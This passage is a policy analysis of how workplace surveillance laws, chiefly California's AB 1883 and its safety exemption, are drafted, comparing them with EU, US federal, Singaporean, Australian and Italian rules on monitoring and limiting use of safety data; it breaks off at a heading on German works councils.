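The safety clause in California's AB 1883 is ambiguous. It may permit nothing that the law bans, or it may let an employer use AI to read workers' emotions or record their brain signals as long as the aim is safety. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no court has ruled on the clause. The successive drafts show how the ambiguity arose, and a few words could have prevented it.

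### How California's clause changed

Isaac Bryan, a member of the state Assembly, introduced the bill in February 2026. The first version had no safety clause. Legislators then rewrote both the ban and the clause several times:

| Version | Tools the ban covered | Safety clause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Tools that incorporate emotion recognition or neural data collection, among others | None |
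| 13 April | Tools used to infer emotion or collect neural data, among other uses | Allows safety uses, "provided that" the tool makes no AI inferences of the listed kinds |
| 18 May | As in April, with small changes | As in April, but no longer lists facial data |
| 2 July | AI tools "capable of" inferring emotion or collecting neural data | Drops "provided that" and refers back to the ban |
| 21 August | Tools that use AI "for" either purpose | As in July |

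The April clause had a small effect. At that time the ban covered emotional inferences made by any method, while the clause's condition concerned only AI. An employer could therefore have used a simple alarm that went off when a lone worker's heart rate passed a set number, even if somebody called that a sign of panic, but could not have used AI to do the same thing.

In the Senate, Bryan agreed to remove most of the bans, including those on gait analysis, inferences about union activity or protected characteristics, and the use of facial recognition to discipline workers. The April condition had listed several of these practices, so it no longer matched the bill. The drafters replaced it with a shorter phrase, which became law as section 1581(b). It lets an employer use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of subdivision (a), which contains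 the ban.

### Two readings of the enacted clause

On the broad reading, the words after "if" limit only "otherwise", so an employer may use any tool to ensure safety, and may use a tool for other purposes if the ban does not cover it. The punctuation supports this reading, because a comma separates safety from the rest and there is none before "if". Courts also try to give every provision some effect. If the condition applied to safety uses too, the clause would permit nothing new, because tools outside the ban are already lawful.

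The lawyers who drafted the bill may once have read it this way. The Legislative Counsel's office drafts California bills and summarizes each one in a digest. The July digest described the bill as exempting a tool "to the extent that its use is to ensure safety". Those words were gone from the 13 August digest, although the clause itself had not changed. Perhaps somebody noticed that the summary was wrong, but an employer could argue that the change was only tidying. California courts give weight to digests but are not bound by them.

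On the narrow reading, "to ensure safety, or otherwise" means "for safety or any other purpose", and the condition applies to both. The marked-up July text supports this reading, since the reference to subdivision (a) appears where the April condition was and seems to have the same effect in fewer words. The argument about redundancy is also weaker than it looks, because the second half of the clause is redundant on either reading, and legislators often add a sentence to reassure people who fear that a law is wider than it is. Cities and counties had expressed that fear.

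The official analyses support the narrow reading, mainly because they don't mention an exemption for safety uses. The Senate's privacy committee wrote in June that the coming amendments would "dramatically narrow the bill", and described the remaining ban without such an exemption. The Assembly's final analysis doesn't mention one either, though it lists the Senate's changes in detail, including where someone may file a lawsuit. Exempting every safety use would have been a larger concession than most of those on the list. Neither analysis explains why "provided that" disappeared.

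Commentators writing before the governor signed the bill disagreed about its safety exemption. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) read it narrowly, saying employers may use tools for safety or other purposes if the tools fall outside the banned specifications. HR Brew's *California lawmakers look to curb use of emotional AI at work* described technology designed to ensure safety as an exception. HR Dive, another trade publication, wrote that the law would permit "such tools" for safety, which could mean surveillance tools in general or the banned ones.

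The narrow reading is probably right, because the history explains the wording better than the grammar does, but an employer could reasonably argue for the broad one. The choice would matter most for SmartCap, headgear that detects fatigue from brain signals. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Workplace surveillance tools* (2026) notes that the vendor markets it for safety, but that the customer owns the real-time data, which is stored in the cloud, and can configure its own reports. On the narrow reading, a California mine could not use it. On the broad reading, the mine could use it for safety with no duty under this law to show that it works, limit who wears it or delete the data.

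Adding "in either case" after "if" would have settled the question in favour of the narrow reading. A legislature that wanted the broad reading could have written "even if the tool meets those specifications" after "safety", and its members would then have had to defend that choice openly.

### "Capable of" and "for"

Between July and August, the ban shifted from restricting tools by what they can do to restricting them by what the employer uses them for. This affects which tools are covered and how an inspector proves a breach.

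A ban on tools "capable of" inferring emotion is easy to enforce, because an inspector can read the product manual and an employer cannot defend itself by saying that it never opened the emotion report. But the wording covers far too much, as a literal reading of the footnote in the EU guidelines would. An employer might have broken the law by installing ordinary video-call software that could guess at somebody's mood. Legislators had heard a similar worry about the earlier wording. The California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), an analysis of the May text, gives the example of a security camera with AI that can detect a person's unease.

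With "for", the law no longer covers an employer that merely owns such a camera. The inspector has to show what the employer did with it, using settings, dashboards or reports. An employer can buy a product that reads emotions, promise not to use that function, and turn it on later without anyone outside the company noticing. Software that infers anger as one step towards a general "risk score" is also harder to classify. The vendor will say that the tool is for assessing risk, but the statute also covers inferring emotions, so that argument should fail if the inference can be proved.

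The new wording created a further loophole, probably by accident. The law now bans tools that use AI "for" collecting neural data. A headband might collect brain signals with ordinary electronics and use AI only to interpret them. Its vendor could argue that the ban does not apply because the AI collects nothing. If the AI detects fatigue, the ban on inferring emotions may not apply either. Banning AI for "collecting or analysing neural data" would have covered both steps.

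The Assembly's final analysis still described the ban as covering tools "capable of" these things, although the text had changed nine days before the Assembly's last vote. Anyone who cites legislative history should therefore check each analysis against the version of the bill it is meant to describe.

A drafter could take a position between the two by banning employers from using such a function or leaving it switched on. An inspector could check this in the settings, and employers could keep a camera that had the function as long as they disabled it. But employers would need products that let them actually turn the function off, and would have to check the settings after every update.

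### The defence and aviation exemption

Section 1583 of the same law contains a much tighter exemption. It covers surveillance tools relating to the development of aircraft for the national airspace, or of products and services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. It applies only to operations covered by a federal statute, a federal regulation or a binding federal contract, and only where using the tool is reasonably necessary to comply.

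An employer relying on this section must point to a document that others can read. If a company says that federal rules require it to monitor engineers, a prosecutor can ask which rule and whether it calls for this tool. An employer that relies on "to ensure safety" has no such document to point to, because the law does not define safety or specify who must identify the danger.

Legislators are unlikely to have attached these conditions to national defence and none to workplace safety, which is another reason to prefer the narrow reading of section 1581(b).

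Section 1583 has weaknesses as a model. A contractor can help negotiate the contract that later makes the monitoring "necessary". It also has no limit on reusing the data and no end date. The exemption first appeared in May. California Target Book's *Workplace surveillance tools* (2026) lists disclosures in which Boeing and American Airlines reported lobbying on the bill earlier in the year, though these do not show what either company asked for.

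A safety exemption could require the employer to name an existing safety duty, such as a rule on exposure to a particular gas. This would exclude vague claims, but also new dangers that no regulator has yet addressed.

### What employers said a strict law would block

Business groups told legislators that strict wording would ban ordinary safety tools, including those that show who is in a building during an emergency, detect shouting or calls for help, notice unsafe driving, identify thieves or missing people, and flag inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Local governments worried about key fobs, GPS trackers and chat programs. Fresno County thought the bill could impede its response to threats of workplace violence.

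The enacted law does not ban most of these tools. Emergency headcounts and key fobs do not involve anyone's feelings. The ban also does not cover software that recognises the word "help" or measures loudness, but it probably covers software that detects distress in a voice. Employers may use a camera to detect a punch but not to predict one from an angry face. The employers have a point here, since the earlier warning would be more useful if such software worked.

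The legal status of cameras that monitor drivers is less certain than it should be. The first version of the bill defined emotion recognition technology, but the April amendments deleted the definition, and the enacted law does not say what an "emotional state" is. California also has no equivalent of the EU recital on fatigue and pain. A drowsiness alarm is probably lawful, because fatigue is not an emotion in ordinary English, but a haulier's lawyer could not be sure. One sentence excluding fatigue, pain and loss of consciousness would have answered the objection without weakening the ban.

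Employers sometimes object to wording that protects workers in unexpected ways. AB 1883 is not limited to biometric data, so it covers software that infers emotions from typed messages. The European Commission thinks the EU ban does not cover such software. But AB 1883 might not cover some tools that monitor how workers speak. HR Dive describes Patty, an AI assistant that Burger King has built into employees' headsets and that can identify phrases associated with friendliness. Counting how often someone says "please" is arguably not an inference about how they feel.

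Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the Assembly committee that other methods could do the tasks in the employers' examples just as well. That is true of the headcount, which a badge reader can do, but the claim needs evidence in each case. There is some evidence for detecting drowsiness, because the cameras in the Australian freight study worked without reading brain signals. A mine where goggles or dust hide drivers' eyes may have fewer options, and a strict ban on neural data would be hardest on such a mine.

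Legislators responded to the objections by removing bans. Business groups had said that analysing how employees walk could help them organise a warehouse. A narrow exemption for warehouse layout, limited to data without names, would have met that objection. Instead the Senate removed the gait ban from AB 1883, so the bill no longer stops an employer from using gait analysis to decide whom to dismiss. Omitting a workable exemption may leave workers with less protection than allowing a few defined exceptions.

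Even after these changes, the California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) described the bill as severely restraining workplace safety tools. It also reported that employees could sue under the bill, though the Senate had already removed that right. Its example of productivity monitoring is wrong too, unless the software reads emotions or neural data. Legislators who hear such claims should ask for the name of a product, the function affected and the words in the bill that would ban it.

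### Other ways to limit monitoring

**Naming a place.** AB 1331, another Californian bill, began in 2025 as a broad limit on monitoring workers in staff-only areas and off duty. The final version covers only bathrooms, according to the California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026). Employers may not monitor employees there, and employees may leave outside any wearables, tracking apps and radios that record location.

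California already prohibited audio and video recording in workplace toilets, locker rooms and changing rooms unless a court had authorised it, so AB 1331 mainly adds coverage of trackers, which can show how long somebody spent in the toilet without recording audio or video.

A ban on monitoring in a named place is simple to apply because nobody has to judge the employer's purpose. It works well for bathrooms, where monitoring is hardly ever justified. Staff break rooms are harder, since an employer might put a camera there after an assault. AB 1331 avoided that problem when it was narrowed to leave out break rooms. A drafter who wanted to include them could borrow the older law's exception for court orders, which would suit a rare investigation but be far too slow for a routine hazard. The right to leave devices outside also carries a small safety risk, because a lone worker may leave a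 panic alarm behind.

**Attaching conditions to each use.** The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, a US federal law, bans most private employers from giving workers lie detector tests, including voice stress tests. It then allows polygraphs in a few situations. An employer investigating a theft may ask an employee to take one, but only if:

- there is an ongoing investigation into a specific loss to the business;
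- the employee had access to the missing property;
- the employer has a reasonable suspicion that this employee was involved;
- the employee receives a signed statement, before the test, that sets out the incident and the reasons for suspicion.

The employer must keep the statement for three years. The examiner may not ask about religion, politics, sexual behaviour or trade unions, and may conduct no more than five tests a day. The employee can stop the test at any time. Firms that guard facilities important to public health or safety, such as nuclear plants and water supplies, may also test applicants for certain security jobs, under similar rules.

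The exemption applies only if the employer meets these conditions, which is its most useful feature for a drafter. If the employer skips one, the test is unlawful, even if the employer's suspicion was sound. The employer also needs evidence beyond the test result to dismiss someone. But the facts that justified the test, such as access and suspicion, can count as that evidence, which weakens the protection.

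The 1988 Act has two larger faults as a model. It exempts federal, state and local government employers, whatever their reason for testing. It also never requires anyone to show that polygraphs work, so an employer can follow every procedure and still use an unreliable test. In 2003 the US National Research Council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate to screen federal employees for security risks.

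**Allowing no exception.** Article 7 of the EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive bars companies such as delivery and ride-hailing apps from using automated systems to process any personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, infer a worker's health, process private conversations, or collect data while the person is not working or offering to work. The ban protects self-employed couriers as well as employees, whereas AB 1883 lost its protection for independent contractors in August.

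Because the directive has no safety exception, platforms cannot stretch one, but disputes are likely to be about its definitions instead. A ride-hailing company that wanted to detect drowsy drivers would have to argue that drowsiness is neither a psychological state nor information about health, and the second claim would be hard to defend. The ban may therefore allow some accidents that drowsiness detection would have prevented. The loss is probably modest, because the company can still log drivers off after a fixed number of hours, and the directive does not affect drowsiness warnings that carmakers build into vehicles. Platforms also still have a duty to protect safety, because the directive forbids them to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health.

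An absolute ban suits cases like this, where the employer has decent alternatives and the person monitored has little power to object. A conditional exemption is better when people would die without the monitoring.

### A model exemption

The exemption below assumes a law whose section 1 bans AI tools that infer a worker's emotional or mental state, or that collect or analyse neural data. The exemption would not apply to a tool that section 1 does not ban, such as an ordinary drowsiness camera.

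> **Section 2. Preventing serious injury**
>
> (1) An employer may use a tool banned by section 1 only to prevent death or serious physical injury from a specific hazard that the employer has described in writing.
>
> (2) The employer may monitor only people whose current task could cause that injury or expose someone to it.
>
> (3) The tool may operate only where and while they perform that task.
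>
> (4) The tool may produce only a warning of the hazard, given to the worker or to someone who can act on it at once. The employer must remove or disable every other function that section 1 bans.
>
> (5) Before first use, the employer must have written evidence, from comparable working conditions, of how often the tool detects the hazard and how often it gives false warnings. The employer must also record why less intrusive measures would not protect people as well.
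>
> (6) Nobody may use the tool's output except to respond to the hazard or to comply with a court order. In particular, nobody may use it to decide pay, performance ratings, discipline or dismissal.
>
> (7) This permission ends two years after first use unless the employer renews the evidence in subsection (5) using its own results.
>
> (8) Section 1 applies in full to an employer that does not meet every condition in this section. Nothing here overrides a duty under another law.

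Each restriction makes some useful monitoring harder.

1. **Harm.** "Serious physical injury" is narrower than "safety", which people stretch almost without noticing. The Assembly's privacy committee described AB 1883's April clause as allowing tools for "safety or security purposes", although the clause mentioned only safety. Another committee gave access to a secure area as an example of a safety-related purpose. The narrower wording excludes theft, and also some real harm to health, such as stress or slow damage to a worker's back. A legislature that wants to permit monitoring for those reasons should write a separate exemption, because the evidence and the alternatives will differ.

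2. **Persons.** A crane operator falls within subsection (2), while the clerk who schedules the crane does not. As with drowsiness alarms on high-risk shifts, narrower monitoring also makes the alarms more reliable. The cost is that the employer must single people out, and some may feel that their colleagues see them as dangerous. It will also miss the occasional accident caused by someone whom nobody thought to include.

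3. **Place and time.** This stops the tool from running during breaks, which a software update eventually made possible for Trimac's microphones. But some of the danger from fatigue comes after work, when people drive home from a night shift. Under this wording the employer could not monitor them on the road. It would have to offer a taxi or change the shift, which would probably protect them better anyway.

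4. **Function.** This is the condition that most directly addresses products with many features. It permits a message to a dispatcher, which seemed to help in the Australian freight study. A stricter version would allow only a closed-loop system, which passes nothing on. Small employers may struggle with this condition, since they buy whatever package a vendor sells and may find that no vendor will remove the emotion report.

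5. **Proof.** Evidence from a laboratory or a sunny test track will not do if the tool is for night work. The requirement favours established products over new ones, which cannot collect evidence from real workplaces until somebody uses them. A legislature could allow short trials with volunteers, though volunteers at work may not feel free to refuse. Larger firms can also afford better studies, so an industry body might commission one for everybody. Any study should disclose who paid for it.

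6. **Reuse.** An employer may learn from the tool that a driver keeps falling asleep. Under subsection (6) it may stop the shift or move the driver to other work, but may not use the record to dismiss them. Some employers will find this absurd, and their insurers may agree. A softer rule could follow the polygraph law and require independent evidence before any dismissal, provided that the reasons for monitoring did not count as that evidence. The flat rule is easier to enforce, and workers have less reason to cheat a device that cannot cost them their job. Research from Cornell University, which the Senate's privacy committee cited, found that people object less to AI monitoring when it supports their development than when it judges them.

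7. **Expiry.** A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless somebody renews it. California's general privacy law, the CCPA, once had an exemption for data about workers. It lapsed, and since January 2023 employees of the larger companies that the law covers have had its protection. Without an end date, campaigners would have needed a majority to repeal the exemption, whereas its supporters needed one to keep it. In the model clause, each employer has its own date, so a device that works could go dark because of a missed deadline, and some renewals will be a formality. Two years is a guess at a reasonable period. Mines with few accidents may need longer to collect useful figures.

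8. **Losing the permission.** Subsection (8) borrows its main idea from the polygraph law. Without it, an employer that reused fatigue readings to set bonuses might have broken one condition but still keep the exemption. The rule is harsh on an employer that made one honest mistake, such as a headset left running through lunch. A legislature could give the employer a few days to correct an accidental breach, as long as it deletes the data and tells the workers affected.

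## Limiting what is done with safety data

A mine could meet every condition of the model exemption and still end up with a list of which drivers nearly fell asleep and when. Subsection (6) forbids the mine to discipline anyone because of the list. But a manager who has read it may look harder for another reason to dismiss a driver it names, and nobody outside the mine would know. A court could also order the mine to produce the list, for example if somebody injured in a crash sued.

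An exemption mostly controls the collection of data, which may be kept after the reason for collecting them has passed. The safest system therefore keeps no record. If somebody has to see the data, a statute can restrict how they use them. An official promise gives much less protection, as people in Singapore discovered.

### Warnings that stay in the vehicle

The European Union's General Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144*, requires manufacturers to build drowsiness and distraction warnings into new cars, vans, lorries and buses. The drowsiness requirement has applied to newly approved models since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. For distraction warnings, the dates were July 2024 and July 2026.

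Both must be closed-loop systems. Under Article 6(3), they may not continuously record or keep any data beyond what they need to give the warning. Third parties may never access the data, and the systems must delete it immediately after processing.

A drowsiness warning system judges the driver's alertness from how the vehicle is driven. The technical annex published by the Austrian Parliament requires it to work in normal operation without biometric information about anyone in the vehicle. A distraction warning system may use a camera to work out where the driver is looking, but the annex published by the Council of the European Union forbids it to identify the driver.

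The words "third parties" may leave a gap. Under the GDPR, an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is not a third party, and a haulier might claim to be that organisation for the lorries it owns. In practice, the claim should not give the haulier any data, because the data is deleted immediately.

This protection gives up some safety benefits. The European Union estimates that fatigue is a factor in 10 to 25 per cent of road crashes. A closed-loop alarm cannot alert a dispatcher, and in the Australian freight study alerting dispatchers removed most of the remaining drowsiness events. It also cannot show a company which rosters produce tired drivers. For crash investigations, the same regulation requires a separate event data recorder, which stores information such as speed and braking around a collision without identifying the vehicle's owner. Authorities may use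 these data only for accident research and analysis.

The closed-loop rule almost certainly does not apply to cameras that fleets add later. The regulation is a type-approval law, so it governs what a manufacturer must show before it can sell a model, and a haulier fitting its own camera is not seeking that approval. A new lorry may therefore have two systems monitoring the same driver, one that must delete its data at once and another that keeps clips for weeks, subject only to data protection and employment law.

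However, the built-in warning weakens the haulier's case for the second camera, because the company can no longer compare that camera with having no alarm. Lawmakers could go further by extending Article 6(3) to any drowsiness or distraction system in a vehicle used for work, with an exception for live messages to a dispatcher.

### Electronic logs in American lorries

A closed loop is impossible when a device exists to let somebody else check its data. American inspectors, for example, need records to enforce the limits on lorry drivers' hours. The history of electronic logging devices shows how a statute can limit the use of such records, and which users it can miss.

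In 2010 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration ordered carriers with poor records on working hours to install electronic recorders. An association of owner-operators sued, and in August 2011 a federal appeals court set the rule aside because the agency had not addressed a legal requirement to ensure that the devices did not lead to harassment of drivers. For example, a dispatcher who can see that a resting driver still has legal hours left can wake him and tell him to get moving.

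In 2012, Congress passed a law that required most drivers to use electronic logging devices and restricted the use of the devices' data. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) then issued the final rule, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015). A quarter of the rule's key components concern harassment, according to *ELD mandate's anti-harassment provisions and when they take effect*, an article in the trade magazine CCJ.

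Some of these protections are technical. Guidance from FMCSA (2017) describes a mute function that stops the device from interrupting a driver in the sleeper berth, and limits on how drivers and carriers may edit logs. When a driver uses the lorry for authorised personal trips, the device records location to within about ten miles instead of one. Drivers can also file a written complaint of harassment with the agency.

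The 2012 law restricts the government's use of the data more than the employer's. Under the text on govinfo, the Secretary of Transportation may use the data only to enforce motor carrier safety and related regulations. The Secretary must also take "appropriate measures" to ensure that enforcement personnel use the data only to check compliance with the hours rules. A roadside inspector should therefore not search a log for evidence of anything else.

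When the owner-operators challenged the new mandate, an appeals judge asked in September 2016 whether the data might be used to enforce more than the rules on working hours. Overdrive's *Will enforcement use ELD data for purposes beyond hours of service?* reports that the government's lawyer pointed to an official December 2015 policy limiting use of the data. The court upheld the mandate the following month. The arrangement is weak because Congress told the Secretary to arrange suitable measures but did not directly forbid officers to misuse a log, and the provision sets no penalty for those who do.

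Employers have far more freedom. J. J. Keller (2024), a company that sells compliance services, explains that a carrier commits harassment only if its actions are connected to the logging device and lead the driver to break specified rules on working hours. A separate ban on coercion covers threats meant to make drivers break a wider range of rules. But a carrier that uses the logs to question a forty-minute stop, rank drivers by miles covered or dismiss the slowest has not necessarily done either, because its drivers may still be obeying every safety rule.

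Heavy Duty Trucking reported that, in a regulator's survey before the mandate, few drivers felt harassed, and those with electronic logs reported no more harassment than those with paper ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but the carriers using electronic logs had not yet been forced to adopt them. The survey is also weak evidence about ordinary performance management, which a driver may dislike without calling it harassment.

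A better statute would have restricted employers as well as officials. It could have let carriers use log data to plan legal journeys and check compliance with the hours rules, but required other evidence for any decision about pay or dismissal. The government had good reason to control other uses of the data because it had made the logging devices compulsory for safety. Carriers would object that they already had telematics for managing their fleets, and many did, but they had chosen to buy that equipment.

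### Contact tracing in Singapore and Australia

Singapore's government launched TraceTogether, a contact-tracing programme, in March 2020. Phones, and later small tokens, exchanged Bluetooth signals so that health officials could find people who had been near someone infected with COVID-19. Ministers assured the public that the data would be used only for contact tracing, and the programme's privacy statement contained the same assurance. By the end of the year more than 70 per cent of residents had joined.

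In January 2021 a home affairs minister told Singapore's parliament that the police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations. The Criminal Procedure Code lets the police order people to hand over data, and no law exempted TraceTogether. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the programme, said he had not thought of the code when he gave his earlier assurance. The police had already sought the data in a murder case.

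The promise could be broken without anyone intending it, because a general police power had applied to the data from the beginning. In February parliament passed a law that restricted police use to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping, and made misuse an offence. The law was firmer than the original promise but offered less protection.

Australia legislated in May 2020, within three weeks of releasing its own app, COVIDSafe. The statute made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use the app's data for anything except contact tracing and a few related purposes, such as investigating breaches of the statute. It overrode other laws, so the police could not use their ordinary powers to obtain the data. It also made it a crime to require anyone to use the app, so employers could not make it a condition of work. The government had to delete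 the central data once the health minister decided the app was no longer needed.

But the statute covered only one app. Western Australia ran a separate check-in system, SafeWA, which it had also presented as a contact-tracing tool. In June 2021 the state government disclosed that police had obtained check-in records, including for a murder investigation, and the state then passed its own law. A statute that names one product protects only that product's data, and the same information may remain available from another system.

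Strict limits on data also did not make COVIDSafe useful. When the government closed the app in August 2022, it reported that the app had found only 17 close contacts whom human tracers had missed.

An employer's notice that it films drivers "for safety purposes only" is closer to Singapore's promise than to Australia's statute, because even a sincere employer may have to hand the footage to the police or a litigant. The model exemption has a similar weakness, because subsection (8) preserves duties under other laws. That wording is sensible for safety inspections, but a legislature that wanted protection like Australia's would have to replace it with a list of the powers that cannot be used to obtain the data. A prosecutor might then lose evidence of a serious crime, which is why Singapore's parliament allowed exceptions.

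### Impaired-driving technology in new American cars

Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 requires new passenger vehicles to have technology that passively detects an impaired driver and then prevents or limits driving, but Congress included no rule on the data. The car may detect impairment by monitoring the driver's performance, measuring blood alcohol, or both. The definition reproduced in the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), does not limit what the car may record, how long it may keep the record or who may see it.

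Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) correctly tells critics that the law does not authorise anyone to collect, store, sell or share driver data, but carmakers can collect data without that authorisation. General Motors sold records of hard braking without any mandate. Unless another law forbids it, a manufacturer could store a record that a car had blocked its owner from starting it, and insurers, police officers and employers with company cars would all have reasons to want that record.

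The range of conditions the cars may check for has already grown. NHTSA's advance notice of a possible rule, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), focused on alcohol but also included drowsiness and distraction. The agency argued that Congress had not limited the law to alcohol and that the same sensors might detect all three. This is a reasonable reading of the word "impaired", and the added safety benefit could be large. But a car has to watch the driver throughout the journey to detect distraction, whereas a breath sensor could test for alcohol before the car moves.

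No standard exists yet. The law set a deadline of November 2024 and allowed an extension of up to three years. In February 2026 NHTSA reported that it knew of no commercially available technology that could detect alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and the agency warned that even 99.9 per cent accuracy could mean millions to tens of millions of errors. A 0.1 per cent error rate across all those trips would produce 227 million errors, so the agency may have been counting only some trips. It listed privacy among the issues it must resolve before proposing a rule, and gave no date for the proposal.

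Congress has debated whether to keep the mandate. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to defund it, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a 2027 funding bill that would block money for the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). Under the amendment, the Secretary "may study" the technology instead. In late October Fix's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), an opinion column critical of the mandate, noted that the agency had still not formally proposed a rule. In mid-November the Senate's appropriators were still drafting their own version of the funding bill.

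The potential benefit is much greater than for most of the monitoring described so far. Crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit killed 12,429 people in 2023, and MADD cites an insurance industry institute's estimate that the technology would eventually save more than 10,000 lives a year. Because fear of surveillance is one of the arguments against the mandate, a benefit this large is a strong reason to add a data rule. Congress could borrow the European wording on closed loops and immediate deletion. A data rule would not satisfy people who object to a car overruling its driver or fear it will strand sober drivers, but MADD has offered to work with legislators on privacy.

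### Limits on discipline

California's SB 947 leaves employers free to collect and keep data but restricts some of the decisions they base on it. Governor Newsom vetoed a predecessor, SB 7, in 2025, according to the law firm Crowell's alert *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). He signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers from relying solely on an automated decision system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. It defines such a system as software that produces a simplified output, such as a score or classification, to assist or replace human judgement, which should include many driver scores and AI flags. An employer that relies primarily on such an output must have a person corroborate it. If that person cannot corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading,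 the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system, and describe the employee's data on request.

If police direct a bus through a red light, as workers described in Rochester, and the manager sees this in the clip, SB 947 would bar the manager from using the flag to discipline the driver. This protects drivers against false alarms but does little to stop employers from using safety footage for other purposes. If a drowsiness camera films a driver eating at the wheel, the clip confirms it, and the employer can discipline him.

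Scores are a harder case because the person checking one may use the same data that produced it. A manager could confirm a low score by reading the list of events behind it, without asking whether any of them was dangerous. The federal polygraph law is stricter on this point, since an employer needs evidence beyond the test result. SB 947 also doesn't cover bonuses, shifts or pay, so a score can hurt a driver without any formal discipline.

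CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) describes how legislators narrowed the bill. Earlier versions would have given workers a copy of the previous 12 months of data, but the final law gives them only a description. The law kept a useful rule about the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. The employer is better placed to prove this because it has the records.

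SB 947 has no exemption for safety systems. It also bans using automated systems to infer an employee's protected status, which includes disability. A fatigue tool that marked a driver as probably having sleep apnoea might therefore break the law even if the employer only wanted to prevent a crash.

Similarly, Article 22 of the EU's GDPR generally protects people from significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An employer whose managers simply follow a score might face the same argument.

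### Choosing the settings

Employers can build many of these limits into a system's settings and combine them. A haulier might use in-cab alarms for everyone, save short clips of near-collisions and delete those clips after two weeks. A short retention period needs an exception for serious crashes, because destroying evidence a court will need may be unlawful. The exception should cover only the clip of the crash, and the rest of the month's footage should still be deleted on schedule.

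| Design choice | Safety benefit kept | Misuse prevented | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-only alert with immediate deletion | The driver gets a warning while there is still time to act | Discipline, scoring, sale and police requests, since no record exists | Nobody can help a driver who ignores the alarm |
| Event clips instead of continuous recording | Managers can check alarms, coach drivers and investigate crashes | Browsing through ordinary journeys and breaks | The employer can add new events to the trigger list, and the clips can still reach a disciplinary file |
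| Pooled reports without names | The employer can find dangerous routes, shifts and workstations and change them | Singling out individuals for discipline or lower pay | Managers may recognise people in small groups, and the reports come too late for a driver who is drowsy now |
| Short, fixed retention period | There is time to review an event and coach the driver promptly | Searching old footage for a reason to dismiss someone, and large leaks | It does not restrict use before deletion, or reach copies that somebody has saved elsewhere |

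## Approval, inspection and remedies

An employer can usually change a safety system's settings at will. It can lengthen a retention period or turn live viewing back on, and nobody outside the company will notice. Limits on the system last only if somebody else can check for breaches and stop them. Who can do this depends on the country and on how long the system has been running.

### Approval in Italy

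Article 4 of Italy's Workers' Statute (1970) requires approval before an employer first uses equipment that could let it monitor work from a distance. The employer may install such equipment only for organisational or production needs, for safety at work or to protect company property, and must first reach an agreement with union representatives. If the representatives refuse, or if there are none, the employer can ask the labour inspectorate for authorisation. Liguori (2026), in *Geolocalizzazione dei veicoli aziendali*, a lawyer's article on vehicle tracking, stresses that monitoring workers may be only a side effect of these purposes.

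Employers don't need approval for tools that workers use to do their jobs, so they have a reason to call monitoring software a work tool. According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, a car dealership argued that software it had used since 2013 was a work tool. The Garante rejected the argument and fined the company €120,000 for its use of the software and for misusing employees' biometric data.

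The safety ground is fairly easy to meet. Canella Camaiora's *Monitoring employees between geolocation and video surveillance*, a law firm's guide, explains that the inspectorate accepts GPS for locating vehicles after accidents or thefts. Since 2023 an authorisation has not had to list number plates, provided that the tracking is proportionate and not continuous. This saves growing fleets a lot of paperwork, but it makes the approval depend on how the system works, so a software update may affect it more than adding vehicles.

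In one recent decision, the Garante fined a company €50,000 over vehicle tracking that an inspectorate had authorised. According to the German blog datenschutz notizen, the authorisation required non-continuous tracking, but the company tracked vehicles continuously, kept the data for 180 days, and left out a "privacy button" that would have let employees stop the tracking during private trips.

Another decision, of 28 May 2026, concerned a system that recorded each vehicle's position every 60 seconds and showed it to managers live. Drivers could not switch it off during breaks. The system tracked only vehicles, but a paper register showed who had been driving them. The Garante called this practically continuous monitoring, and held that a union agreement is necessary but not always enough, because employers must also obey data protection law. The company then changed the interval to 15 minutes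 and permanently disabled the live view, which suggests that it had never needed live tracking or such frequent recording. The Garante fined the company only €6,000.

The seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred Italia received a larger fine. MLex's *Italian agricultural retailer fined €120,000 for GDPR breach* (2026) reports that the company scored employees on driving data that included private trips, and shared data with other firms in its group. *ETid 3043*, an entry in Enforcement Tracker's database of GDPR fines, dates the decision to December 2025 and lists an insufficient legal basis as the main violation.

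Article 4 gives employers a stronger reason to comply than most of these fines do. An employer may use the data for any purpose connected with the job, including discipline, but only if it followed the approval procedure, told workers how it would monitor them and obeyed data protection law. In the May 2026 case, the Garante held that the company could not lawfully use the tracking data in disciplinary proceedings it had begun against a driver.

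This rule also has a drawback for workers. An Italian haulier with a properly approved tracker may be able to use data it collected for safety to discipline drivers, which the model exemption would forbid.

### Works councils in Germany

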